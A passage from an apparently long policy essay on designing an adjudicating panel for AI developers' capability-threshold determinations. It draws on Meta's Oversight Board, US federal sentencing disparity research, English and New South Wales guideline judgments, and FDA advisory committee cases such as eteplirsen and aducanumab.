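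AI developers would be in that position. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic brought nearly all the cases, as the earlier estimate assumed, each would be a party to about a third of them and would care about every precedent. There might be nobody on the other side with similar money or experience. In a voluntary scheme, a company that disliked the rulings could also threaten to leave, which would remove about a third of the cases.

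A developer would settle by adding the safeguards without asking for a ruling. Anthropic did something like this with Claude Opus 4 and again with Fable 5. Settling is good for safety but removes some of the most informative cases from the record. Suppose a developer has 20 doubtful models, adds safeguards to the 12 that worry it most, and submits the other 8. The panel finds that 7 of the 8 have not crossed the threshold. Under the reason model, each of those 7 rulings ranks a reassuring fact above an alarming one. Later panels would inherit precedents that strongly favour exemption, although the developer had treated most of its doubtful models as dangerous.

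### Getting a fairer sample of cases

If a panel required developers to submit every determination they were unsure of, they would have a reason to stop admitting doubt. Triggers that developers do not control would be safer, such as a score on an agreed test or a complaint from an outside evaluator. Employees could help too. Anthropic promises to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 staff and lets them report breaches of its policy anonymously. If those anonymous reports could also go to the panel, a company would find it harder to withhold an awkward case.

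The panel could also pick routine determinations at random. Anthropic made roughly 36 in eight months, a rate of 54 a year. Suppose four of a year's determinations were wrong and nobody had complained. If each determination had a 10% chance of being checked, the panel would have a 34% chance of picking at least one of the four. Raising the chance of a check to 25% would increase that to 68%, and the panel would have about 14 extra cases a year. Most would need only a short ruling, but those rulings would show what an acceptable determination looks like.

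Publication rules can distort the sample as well. Under the House bill, the Commerce Secretary would publish final emergency orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not refusals to lift one. If a developer fixed the problem during the first 45 days, there might be no public ruling. The published orders would mostly concern severe dangers that a developer had failed or refused to fix, and would be of little use for cases near a threshold. The verifiers' reports would be more representative, because developers would have to publish them whatever their findings.

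### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board shows how a private adjudicator deals with these problems. Under its charter, earlier decisions have "precedential value," and members should treat them as highly persuasive when the facts and policies are substantially similar. The board's published decisions regularly cite previous ones. Meta pays for the board through a trust, which makes it harder for the company to punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the board's funding.

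The board chooses its own cases. In 2022 it received about 1.3 million appeals and issued 12 full decisions, roughly one for every 100,000 appeals. It overturned Meta's original decision in three quarters of those cases. The board looks for difficult and important cases, so this does not mean that Meta was wrong about three quarters of all posts.

Many disputes ended before the board could rule. In 32 of 50 cases that the board shortlisted in 2022, Meta decided that its original decision had been wrong. The board began publishing summary decisions about such reversals in 2023, but gave them no value as precedent. An evaluation panel could do better by recording the facts of each conceded case and the safeguards that the developer accepted. This record should not bind anyone, because nobody would have argued the case, but it would give later panels information that the rulings leave out.

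Meta must carry out the board's decision about a particular post, usually within seven days. It must also respond to the board's broader policy recommendations, but may reject them. The board had made more than 300 recommendations by 2025 and counted about three quarters of them as implemented, in progress or already Meta's practice. This is a respectable record for advice Meta could refuse, though the figure combines completed changes with unfinished ones.

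Meta also keeps control of the rules that the board interprets. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. A developer that accepted a panel's rulings would have the same freedom if it could rewrite its thresholds at will. The panel would at least need advance notice of changes and a rule that new thresholds do not apply to cases already being heard.

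### Whether one company's ruling should bind another

Suppose a panel rules that an Anthropic model "significantly helps" novices to make a known weapon, and OpenAI then presents a model with the same results. OpenAI's framework words its threshold differently, so the panel has not yet interpreted the words that OpenAI promised to follow. Part of the ruling could still apply, because a finding that a written test does not predict success in the laboratory, for example, would be equally relevant to OpenAI's model. A sensible starting point would be to let findings about evidence bind every developer and interpretations of a policy bind only the company that wrote it.

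OpenAI might object that it had no chance to argue in the first case. Courts deal with this by separating the judgment, which binds the parties, from the precedent, which also affects outsiders but lets them argue that their case is different. A panel could go further and invite other developers to submit arguments before it ruled. Those developers would need to see enough of the record to argue about it, which raises the problem of trade secrets again.

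Common wording would make it easier to apply rulings across companies. The House bill would hold all very large developers to the same test of adequacy. But because the test weighs benefits against risks, two equally dangerous models could get different outcomes if one was more useful. A ruling would have to state how much the benefits counted.

Shared precedents would also help with the problems competition creates between developers. Anthropic has made some commitments that depend on whether its competitors have strong safeguards, and it admits it will often lack the information to tell. If every major developer were judged under the same interpretation, the rulings would supply some of that information. A company that accepted a strict ruling would worry less about losing customers to a rival that used a laxer interpretation.

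The main danger of a shared ruling is that one mistake would apply to every company. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models, and any panel has a 10% chance of wrongly exempting a model from safeguards. With three independent panels, the chance that at least one model lacks safeguards is 27% (1 − 0.9³), but the chance that all three do is only 0.1%. With one ruling that binds everyone, both chances are 10%. If an attacker needs only one unprotected model, the shared ruling is safer. If harm grows with the number of unprotected models, the expected harm may be the same either way, but the shared ruling makes the worst outcome much more likely.

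A panel could reduce this danger by applying rulings that require safeguards to every developer, but exemptions only to the company that won them. Developers would fairly complain that the precedents could then only get stricter. The arrangement would be easiest to defend for biological weapons, where a wrong exemption could do far more harm than unnecessary safeguards.

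## Criminal sentencing: what happened to consistency under rules and discretion

If panels ruled on AI evaluations, developers would want to know whether a different panel would have decided their case the same way. Researchers have studied that question in criminal courts for decades. The American federal courts are the best example, because their judges had almost complete discretion over sentences until 1987, followed binding rules until 2005, and have had advisory rules since. England and New South Wales have tried methods closer to precedent.

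### How a crime becomes a sentencing range

Before 1987, a federal judge could choose any sentence up to the maximum Congress had set for the crime, and higher courts rarely reviewed the choice. In a 1974 study, 50 judges in New York and neighbouring states received identical case reports. For one offender, their sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, cite later research suggesting that much of the apparent disagreement arose because judges made different assumptions about how early the parole board would release a prisoner. AI panels could likewise seem to disagree if they made different assumptions about which safeguards a ruling would trigger.

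Liberals in Congress objected to unequal treatment, and conservatives also thought that many judges were too lenient. Together they passed a law in 1984 that created the U.S. Sentencing Commission and required it to write guidelines, which took effect in November 1987. The guidelines give each crime an offence level from 1 to 43 and each offender a criminal history category from I to VI. A table with 258 boxes converts the two into a sentencing range in months.

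Suppose someone points a gun at a shopkeeper, takes $5,000, and later pleads guilty. According to an overview from the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025), robbery starts at offense level 20, brandishing a firearm adds 5 levels, and accepting responsibility can subtract 2, for a final level of 23. The robber has served one earlier prison sentence of more than 13 months, which counts for 3 points, and one of probation, which counts for 1. These 4 points put the robber in criminal history category III, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025) gives a range of 57 to 71 months. At the same offense level, a first offender would face 46 to 57 months, and someone in the highest category 92 to 115.

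The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), effective 1 November 2026, kept these ranges but removed some of the related rules. The Commission had checked all 298 special features that can raise or lower the level for particular crimes, and found 26 that no court had applied in five years. One raised the level for hijacking an aircraft if someone died. Some of these rules dated from 1987, so the Commission had maintained them for almost 40 years for cases that hardly ever arose.

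### From binding rules to advice

Until 2005, judges had to sentence within the range unless they had a recognised ground for a "departure". They could go lower if the offender had helped to prosecute someone else, but only if the prosecutor asked. They could go higher or lower if the case had an unusual feature that the Commission had not adequately considered. Using this second ground was much like distinguishing a precedent, because the judge had to identify a difference and explain why it mattered.

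In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial. In the example, the judge could have added five levels for brandishing a gun even if no jury had found that the robber did so. To fix this, the Court made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate the range and consider it, but they may choose a sentence outside it.

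Three Supreme Court decisions in 2007 settled how much weight the advisory guidelines carry on appeal. In *Rita*, the Court let appeals courts presume that a sentence within the guideline range is reasonable. In *Gall*, it barred them from presuming that a sentence outside the range is unreasonable. In *Kimbrough*, it allowed judges to reject a guideline because they disagreed with the Commission's policy.

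In November 2025, the Commission removed departures, the official reasons for sentencing outside the guideline range, from its manual. Its *2025 Amendments in Brief* explains that courts had increasingly skipped departures and relied on the broad list of considerations that Congress had put in the statute. Judges still start by calculating the range, then weigh all the statutory considerations, as the National Law Review's *2025 Update to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2025) describes.

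### Comparing judges who receive similar cases

A judge who gives long sentences might be harsh or might get worse criminals. Many federal courthouses assign cases at random, and over enough cases this gives each judge a similar mix. Any remaining gap between judges' average sentences then reflects differences in how they sentence.

Random assignment also avoids a circular argument. In 1991 the Commission compared cases that shared the features its guidelines treated as important, and found less variation in sentences than before they took effect. Anderson and colleagues point out that this mostly confirmed that judges were following the guidelines. A study of AI panels would have the same flaw if it defined similar cases by the panels' own list of factors.

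Anderson and colleagues used 77,201 cases filed between 1981 and 1993 in 26 court offices that appeared to assign cases at random. In 1986–87, just before the guidelines, the average sentences of two typical judges in the same office differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93, the gap was about 11%, or 3.9 months. The percentage fell faster than the number of months because sentences were getting longer.

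The timing suggests that the guidelines helped, but Congress had also introduced severe minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, and only about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 came under the guidelines. When Anderson and colleagues followed the same judges and left out 1988 as a transition year, the fall in disparity between judges was too small to rule out chance.

*Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) also found a modest improvement in consistency. The judge's identity accounted for 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24% ten years later, as Yang reports in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2013). These percentages are small because crimes differ so much. Even at 2%, a judge can still add months to a sentence.

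If binding rules had made sentencing more consistent, consistency should have fallen after *Booker*. The legal scholar Ryan Scott published the first test of this in 2010, using 2,659 sentences by ten judges in the federal court based in Boston, according to the blog post *Discrepancies in Criminal Sentencing*. Scott found that the judge's effect on sentence length had roughly doubled. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the more lenient and more severe judges came to differ by over two years on average. Some judges went below the guidelines as often as before, in about 16% of cases, while others did so in up to 53%. Yang objects that several of Scott's results were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with ten judges.

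Yang's own study used 270,334 cases from 163 courthouses that passed a test of random assignment. It measured how many extra months an offender gets from a judge one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average. About one judge in six is at least that harsh.

| Period | Extra months, all prison sentences | Extra months, cases without a mandatory minimum |
|---|---|---|
| October 2000 to April 2003: guidelines binding | 2.6 | 1.6 |
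| May 2003 to January 2005: guidelines binding, stricter appeals | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| January 2005 to November 2007: after *Booker* | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| December 2007 to September 2009: after *Gall* and *Kimbrough* | 5.3 | 3.3 |

If judges' harshness follows a bell curve, two judges picked at random would have differed by about 3 months in the first period and 6 in the last. The published article, Yang (2014), covers almost 400,000 defendants and also concludes that the differences doubled.

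*Booker* probably caused less of this increase than the headline figure suggests. Half of it came before the decision, when the guidelines were still binding and appeal courts had begun reviewing departures more strictly. In cases without a mandatory minimum, where judges had the most freedom, the figure was almost the same at the end of the period as just before *Booker*. Yang also found that judges appointed after *Booker* seemed less attached to the guidelines than those who had worked under the binding version, so some of the effect of removing a rule may appear only as new people take over.

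The Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compared judges with their city's average in 30 major cities. The differences grew more slowly after 2011 but generally persisted, even within one courthouse. Oklahoma City was an exception, according to Law360. Sentences there went from about 7% below the guidelines in 2007–11 to about 19% below in 2011–17, while the city's judges became more alike. The judges moved away from the guidelines together, so a panel's agreement with a written threshold would be a poor measure of its members' agreement with one another.

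### Unlike cases and the power of prosecutors

Anderson and colleagues define disparity as the part of a sentence that depends on who decides it. A system could eliminate disparity and still be unjust, because every judge might apply the same bad rule. Under the current drug table, for example, 25.2 kilograms of crack cocaine leads to the same offence level as 450 kilograms of powder cocaine. Two judges who follow the table are consistent, whether or not crack deserves to count 18 times as much as powder.

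Many judges thought the binding rules forced them to ignore differences that mattered. In a 1996 survey, 73% of federal trial judges said mandatory guidelines were unnecessary. In 2010, 75% thought the advisory system best served the purposes of sentencing, and only 3% preferred the mandatory one. Judges have an interest in their own discretion, but they also see the offenders whom the sentencing table groups together.

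Prosecutors gained influence because they choose the charges. In the robbery example, the prosecutor could also charge the robber with brandishing a firearm during a violent crime, which carries at least 7 years (84 months) on top of any other sentence. The five-level increase for the gun would no longer apply, so the offence level would fall from 23 to 18 and the range for the robbery itself would fall to 33–41 months. Adding the 84 months gives a total of 117–125 months instead of 57–71. If the robber pleads guilty to the firearm charge, the judge must impose the 7 years even if they consider the result excessive.

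There is good evidence that prosecutors use this kind of power. Sentence reductions for helping the prosecution, which need the prosecutor's consent, rose from under 5% of cases in 1989 to nearly 20% in the mid-1990s. Yang found that prosecutors charged mandatory minimums unevenly and seemed to consider which judge had the case. Leaving out cases with mandatory minimums also considerably reduces the measured differences between judges, as the table shows. None of these studies shows how much prosecutors varied before 1987, so we cannot tell from them whether the guidelines reduced total disparity or mostly moved it from judges to prosecutors.

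The evidence on race is mixed too. *Free at Last?* (Yang, 2015) found that Black defendants received sentences two months longer than comparable white defendants after *Booker*. But a literature review from the Washington Sentencing Guidelines Commission quotes another study that found no convincing evidence of a wider gap. Consistency and bias both matter for an AI panel, because two panels could agree with each other while both favoured large developers over small ones.

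A developer has some of the prosecutor's power, since it usually decides which evaluations to run and how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities. A stricter threshold limits what the adjudicator can do with the results but doesn't limit those choices. If a developer skips the slow laboratory study, two panels may reach the same answer from the same limited evidence, and their agreement would not be evidence about the model.

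### Guideline judgments in England and New South Wales

The period after *Booker* is an example of discretion with very little precedent. Federal trial judges do not have to follow one another's sentences, and few publish full reasons for their own. *A Judge's Attempt at Sentencing Consistency After Booker* describes an exception, Jack Weinstein of Brooklyn, who published written reasons for every sentence in the hope of staying consistent. This could help him treat like cases alike, but it did not bind other judges.

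The English Court of Appeal normally treated its sentencing decisions as examples rather than binding precedents, because offenders and their crimes vary so much. But from the early 1980s, it sometimes used an appeal to set out sentences for a whole class of crime. In *Aramah* (1982), it said that importing heroin with a street value of around £100,000 should normally lead to at least 7 years in prison, and £1 million worth to 12 to 14 years. Most of such a judgment was not strictly binding, because the court could have decided one smuggler's appeal without setting a scale for all of them. Trial judges followed it anyway, because the same court would hear any appeal against their sentences.

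The court could also revise its scale. Parliament raised the maximum penalty for drug smuggling in 1985, and the court raised its figures soon afterwards. In 1994, in *Aranguren*, it based the scale on the weight of the pure drug instead of its street value, because prices changed and were hard to establish. Under the new scale, importing 500 grams of heroin or cocaine would normally lead to at least 10 years in prison.

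Nobody properly measured whether the English guideline judgments made judges more consistent. Researchers at Oxford ran a pilot study of judges' sentencing around 1981, but Lord Lane, who headed the judiciary in England and Wales and gave many of the early guideline judgments, refused to let the main study go ahead. An adjudicator that controls access to its own records can block the research needed to show whether its method works.

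England moved to written guidelines mainly because the judgments left large gaps. The court had to wait for a suitable appeal, and until a 1988 reform only defendants could appeal against a sentence. It therefore mostly saw long sentences for serious crimes, and gave little guidance on the thefts and minor assaults that fill the lower courts. Each judgment also dealt with one type of crime, so nobody was responsible for checking that the penalties for burglary were in proportion to those for fraud. In 2002 a government white paper reported that courts in Teesside jailed 20% of house burglars, compared with 41% in Birmingham. Those figures did not adjust for differences between the burglars, but they helped the case for reform.

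The change took more than a decade. An advisory panel began drafting proposals for the Court of Appeal in 1999, but the court could adopt them only when it had an appeal to decide. A council created in 2004 could issue guidelines without waiting for a case, and the present Sentencing Council replaced both bodies in 2010. Courts must now follow its guidelines unless that would be contrary to the interests of justice. Jose Pina-Sánchez and Robin Linacre later studied the council's 2011 guideline on assault and found that sentences for similar assaults varied less after it took effect. This shows that a detailed guideline improved on what came before, but it doesn't show whether such guidelines work better than guideline judgments, because assault had never had a full guideline judgment of the kind that drug smuggling had.

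New South Wales adopted guideline judgments in 1998, partly because its chief justice thought sentences for dangerous driving were inconsistent and often too light. The most useful one for an AI panel is *Henry* (1999), on armed robbery. The court described a typical case in which a young offender with little or no criminal record uses a weapon such as a knife, plans little, commits little or no actual violence, takes a small sum from a vulnerable victim such as a taxi driver, and pleads guilty when the evidence is already strong. It set a range of 4 to 5 years for that case. Judges could go higher or lower depending on how the offender in front of them compared with the typical one.

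Researchers at the state's Judicial Commission studied the driving and robbery judgments and found that sentences became heavier and more consistent. They compared sentences over time, rather than comparing judges who had been randomly assigned cases, so part of the gain in consistency may have come from the lightest sentences disappearing.

The High Court of Australia then limited the method in *Wong* (2001), setting aside a New South Wales guideline that tied sentences for drug importing to the weight of the drug. The majority thought this gave one fact too much importance, and some judges doubted that a court should set numbers for cases it was not deciding. New South Wales issued only a handful of guideline judgments, the last in 2004. Meanwhile, its parliament set standard minimum prison terms for many serious crimes.

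### Databases of past sentences

A judge who can see hundreds of similar cases may not need a higher court to summarise them. Between 1993 and 2003, researchers at the University of Strathclyde worked with Scotland's High Court judges to build a database of past sentences. A judge entered the main features of a case, and the system displayed the spread of sentences for similar ones. Judges did not have to consult the system, and they could choose a sentence outside the usual range without explaining why.

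Judges helped design the Scottish system, but it gradually fell out of use after the researchers handed it to the courts. No published study appears to have measured whether it made sentences more consistent. The public could not search it, so defendants and journalists could not point out when a judge had ignored it.

New South Wales has had a sentencing database since the late 1980s, and judges and lawyers use it routinely. It links statistics to judgments, legislation and appeal decisions, so people have reasons to use it besides looking up statistics. They can narrow the figures by plea, age or criminal record, though a narrower search leaves fewer cases.

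Australian courts warn against relying too much on statistics about past sentences. In *Hili* (2010), the High Court held that judges should apply legal principles consistently rather than aim for matching numbers. A chart of past sentences shows what judges have done, but not why they did it or whether they were right. A list of AI models and their evaluation outcomes, without reasons, would have the same weakness.

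### What AI evaluations could borrow

The method in *Henry* would suit a panel with few cases. In its first dispute about known biological weapons, for example, the panel could describe a typical model that passes most quick tests, has not been studied in a large laboratory trial, and comes from a developer that made a serious effort to elicit its abilities. It could then say that such a model normally needs stronger safeguards and list the facts that would change the answer. Developers would get guidance long before the panel had decided a dozen cases. But nobody would have argued about most of the situations the guidance covered, so the panel should let other developers and outside critics comment before issuing it.

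The histories also suggest that published decisions need someone to enforce them. English guideline judgments were not strictly binding, but trial judges followed them because a higher court could change their sentences. The Scottish database had no such enforcement. An AI panel that could depart from its own rulings without review might end up closer to the Scottish system, however good its search software was.

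Small disagreements have different effects in sentencing and AI evaluation. A judge who is 5 months harsher than average turns a 60-month sentence into a 65-month one. A panel evaluating an AI model usually has to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, so a slightly stricter panel would reverse the outcome in every case that fell between its threshold and another panel's. Crimes also change more slowly than AI models and tests do, and robbing a shop in 2026 is much like robbing one in 1987.

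Federal sentencing differs from AI evaluation most in the number of cases. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* covers 873 judges who sentenced 301,326 people between 2016 and 2020. That is about 60,000 people a year, or 69 for each judge. The earlier estimate for the whole AI industry was 14 to 40 disputed determinations a year, which is fewer than the average judge handles alone.

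We can learn little about an individual judge from even 69 cases a year. Sentences in 1986–87 had a standard deviation of 57 months, so a researcher would need about 2,100 cases from each of two judges to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4.9 months between their average sentences. Anderson and colleagues had to pool data from many judges over several years to measure the typical gap.

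AI panels could not supply that much data. Suppose one panel finds a crossing in 60% of its cases and another in 40%, though both receive the same mix of cases. A researcher would need almost 100 cases from each panel for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the two panels divided 14 to 40 cases a year equally, collecting them would take about 5 to 14 years, and by then both the models and the panel members would have changed.

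The 1974 study gave several judges the same case, which is a better method for a small field. An AI panel could send some of its real files to a second panel that did not know the first panel's answers. If the two disagreed in one case in ten, 20 shared files would give an 88% chance of finding at least one disagreement. The panels could then compare their reasons while the model was still in use.

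## Drug approval: expert votes, agency decisions and precedent

Drug approval resembles AI evaluation more closely than sentencing does. Each year, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a few dozen new drugs can go on sale, often based on ambiguous studies. It has a fixed test, outside experts who vote in public, and a long history of exceptions that later applicants can cite.

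### From application to decision

Since 1962, American law has required "substantial evidence" that a drug works. This means evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would let qualified experts "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug does what its maker claims. Sasinowski, Panico and Valentine explain in *Quantum of Effectiveness Evidence in FDA’s Approval of Orphan Drugs* that the FDA turned this standard into something close to a rule by generally asking for two trials that each reach their main goal with a p value of 0.05 or less. The p value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the drug did nothing.

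FDA doctors and statisticians check the drug company's data and write reviews, and a senior official normally makes the decision. In difficult cases the FDA can first consult an advisory committee of outside medical and scientific experts, usually joined by people who represent patients, consumers and industry. FDA staff write the questions for the committee. The company and the staff present their evidence, and members of the public speak. The committee then votes, but the FDA doesn't have to follow the result.

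### The chance that a useless drug passes

If a drug has no effect, a trial will still show a difference at p < 0.05 about 5% of the time, but half of those false results will make the drug look harmful. The chance that one trial wrongly favours the drug is therefore 2.5%, or 250 in 10,000. The chance that two independent trials both do so is 0.025², or about 6 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary (2026) give the same figures in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. The two-trial figure holds only if the company runs exactly two trials. If it ran five and needed any two to succeed, the chance would be about 59 in 10,000.

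A strict test also rejects useful drugs. Suppose 2,000 of every 10,000 drugs work, and a trial has an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of a working drug.

| | One trial required | Two trials required |
|---|---|---|
| Useful drugs that pass, of 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,280 |
| Useless drugs that pass, of 8,000 | 200 | 5 |
| Useless drugs as a share of those that pass | 11% | 0.4% |

The second trial keeps out 195 useless drugs and 320 useful ones. That may be a good trade for a headache pill but not for a drug that treats a fatal disease with no existing treatment, yet both face the same test. The number of trials is also a weak indicator of their quality. Prasad and Makary point out that even four trials can mislead if they compare the drug with an outdated treatment or measure the wrong outcome.

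Under the two-trial test, a drug company has to show an effect, so running a small trial usually hurts its chances of approval. An AI threshold might not discourage small studies in this way. If a developer only had to report two studies with no significant increase in danger, small studies would help it pass.

### How often the FDA follows the vote

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's later action matched the committee's vote in 88% of the 298 votes that could be compared. For new drugs, the match rate depends on how long the FDA had to act.

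| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA agreed after one year | FDA agreed by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

After one year, the FDA had been stricter than its committee on 22 drugs and more lenient on 8. By November 2022 it had been stricter on 5 and more lenient on 20. The balance shifted because the FDA kept approving drugs, both those the committees had voted for and those they had voted against. Among drugs it eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. Many drugs with a negative vote were approved only years later, when new evidence may have been available, so the FDA was not necessarily overruling the committee. But it asked committees to vote again on only eight drugs, and it approved all eight.

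Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) studied the years 2008 to 2015 and followed each vote for one year. Daval and colleagues report that this study found the FDA went against its committees 22% of the time, and when it did, it was usually stricter than the committee. Their own one-year figures show the same pattern, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline numbers.

Corrected for chance, the agreement on new drugs by November 2022 gives a kappa of about 0.68, which is still substantial. This agreement does not prove that the votes changed the FDA's decisions. Daval and colleagues note that the committees might be persuasive, predict what the FDA was going to do anyway, or have members whom the FDA chose with a particular answer in mind.

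### What a vote adds, and what the question does to it

Before the FDA decides on a drug, an outside committee can raise points that neither the company nor the agency's staff has considered. It also leaves a public transcript. Robert Califf, who has led the FDA twice, told KFF Health News that officials find it extremely useful to hear other experts before deciding (*Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*). But he has also suggested that committees might do better to deliberate without voting. Later applicants can learn very little from a 7 to 6 vote, because members who voted the same way may have had quite different reasons.

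How the FDA words a question also affects what a vote means. Daval and colleagues found that the wording varied substantially even when the underlying decision was the same. For two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, the FDA asked whether it should delay approval until more trial results arrived. The committees voted for delay, but the FDA approved both drugs without waiting. A member could have voted for delay while thinking the drug probably worked, yet the study has to count that vote as negative. An AI panel could avoid some of this confusion by letting the developer and its critics comment on the question before anyone answers it.

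### Fewer meetings and more published rejections

The FDA's drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. Meetings of all FDA advisory committees fell from 38 in 2024 to 14 in 2025 (Lawrence, 2026, *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*). In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency wanted to stop holding votes on individual drugs. He thought the meetings took too much work and preferred to ask committees general questions, such as which outcomes to measure in a particular disease.

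The FDA also seemed to disagree with its committees more often in 2025. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports a count by the investment bank Jefferies. The agency went against 3 of 7 votes that year, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. Seven votes are too few to show a change of policy, because three or more disagreements would occur about 9% of the time even if the true rate had stayed at 16%.

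FDA advisory committees resumed reviewing individual drugs on 30 April 2026, after a nine-month gap (BioSpace, *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*). In July, one panel voted 9–3 that a cell therapy for heart problems in Duchenne muscular dystrophy lacked substantial evidence (Fidler 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). A day later, another panel backed a melanoma treatment that the FDA had rejected twice (Gardner 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*). Whether the meetings continue may depend on who is in charge. The FDA’s drug centre had five directors in 2025, and by December 2026 the FDA again had an acting commissioner (Gardner 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

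Tidmarsh argued that the meetings had become redundant because the FDA now publishes the letters in which it rejects drugs. The agency released a batch of 89 in September 2025 and promised to publish new ones as it sent them. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that a letter explains a decision after the FDA has made it, whereas a meeting lets outsiders comment beforehand. Lurie is right about that, but the letters are more useful as precedent than a bare vote because they give reasons and let companies compare the FDA's refusals with its approvals.

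### Eteplirsen: a decision that was not supposed to be a precedent

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle, and most die young. The biotechnology company Sarepta designed eteplirsen to help about 13% of them produce a shortened form of the protein. Its main study had only 12 patients, all of whom received the drug after the first 24 weeks. Because the study provided so little evidence about walking and strength, the dispute shifted to whether the drug increased dystrophin enough to help patients.

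That question arose because of accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992. It lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease based on a laboratory measure (a surrogate endpoint) that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit.

*Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016) describes how much the drug's apparent effect depended on the method of measurement. Sarepta counted a muscle fibre as positive if it contained any trace of dystrophin, and by that count the share of positive fibres rose from 1.1% to 17.4% after 180 weeks. A test of the actual quantity of dystrophin found an increase of only 0.93% of the normal level. A benchmark that gives a model full credit for partly completing a task could mislead an AI panel in the same way.

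In April 2016 the committee voted 7–3 against ordinary approval, with three abstentions, and 7–6 against accelerated approval, according to RAPS (2016), a professional society for regulatory specialists. Three of the six who favoured accelerated approval represented patients or consumers. Janet Woodcock, the head of the drug centre, had been leaning towards approval since 2014 and later called the questions put to the committee confusing and poorly worded. She told the committee that nobody had set a minimum amount of dystrophin because no drug had ever raised dystrophin levels.

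In June, Woodcock told Sarepta that the FDA expected to approve the drug within four business days if a second group of patients showed a "meaningful increase" in dystrophin. The increase was between 0.22% and 0.32% of the normal level. Woodcock admitted this was disappointing but still decided to approve the drug. She argued that for a devastating disease, rejecting a drug that works can be a worse mistake than approving one that does not.

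Ellis Unger, who supervised the review team, appealed to Califf, then FDA commissioner. Unger warned that the decision could set a precedent for how small a change the FDA would accept. Califf deferred to Woodcock in September and said he was confident that this "unique situation" would not become a precedent, according to Xconomy's *After New Data, FDA Bucks Advisory Panel, Approves Sarepta’s Duchenne Drug*.

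The FDA approved three more drugs of the same type over the next five years, each on the basis of dystrophin.

| Drug | FDA approval | Average increase in dystrophin, as % of the normal level |
|---|---|---|
| Eteplirsen | September 2016 | About 0.3 |
| Golodirsen | December 2019 | 0.9 |
| Viltolarsen | August 2020 | 5.3 |
| Casimersen | February 2021 | 0.8 |

All three did better than eteplirsen on the measure that had decided its case. Under the result model, the eteplirsen decision would have required the FDA to approve them unless they were less safe or weaker in some other relevant way. The FDA at first refused golodirsen over infections and possible kidney damage, but it reversed that decision four months later after Sarepta appealed. When Califf called the eteplirsen case unique, he named no fact that would make the next Duchenne drug different. An AI panel that wants to limit the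 reach of an exceptional ruling has to name the facts that make it exceptional.

### Aducanumab: a reason the committee had not considered

Biogen tested aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, in two large trials with the same design. It stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. Later data showed that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% less than those on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the positive trial, viewed without regard to the negative one, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. One member said yes, eight said no, and two were uncertain.

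In June 2021 the FDA gave aducanumab accelerated approval for a different reason. The drug clearly removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the FDA concluded that this was reasonably likely to slow the disease. It had told the committee that it was not using amyloid as a surrogate endpoint, so members never voted on the reason for approval. Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who had also sat on the eteplirsen committee and later worked on the study by Daval and colleagues.

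Other companies quickly used the new reasoning. Within weeks, Eli Lilly announced it would seek accelerated approval for its own amyloid drug, donanemab. Eisai and Biogen obtained accelerated approval for lecanemab in January 2023. The FDA refused Lilly's request that month because too few patients had taken donanemab for a full year, which was a reasonable way to distinguish the case from aducanumab's. Lecanemab and donanemab both slowed decline in large trials and later received ordinary approval after unanimous committee votes. Biogen stopped selling aducanumab in 2024, before finishing a confirmatory trial.

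### A catalogue of exceptions

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave companies financial incentives to treat diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. It did not change the legal standard of evidence, but two large trials are often impractical with so few patients. The lawyer Frank Sasinowski therefore tried to work out from past approvals what the FDA required in practice.

Sasinowski read the public file on each new orphan drug, excluding cancer drugs, and sorted the approvals into three categories. Conventional approvals had at least two successful trials. A second group used a written exception from the FDA or Congress, such as accelerated approval. The rest had less evidence than usual and fit no written exception, so Sasinowski classed them as case-by-case flexibility.

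| Period | Drugs | Conventional | Written exception | Case by case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
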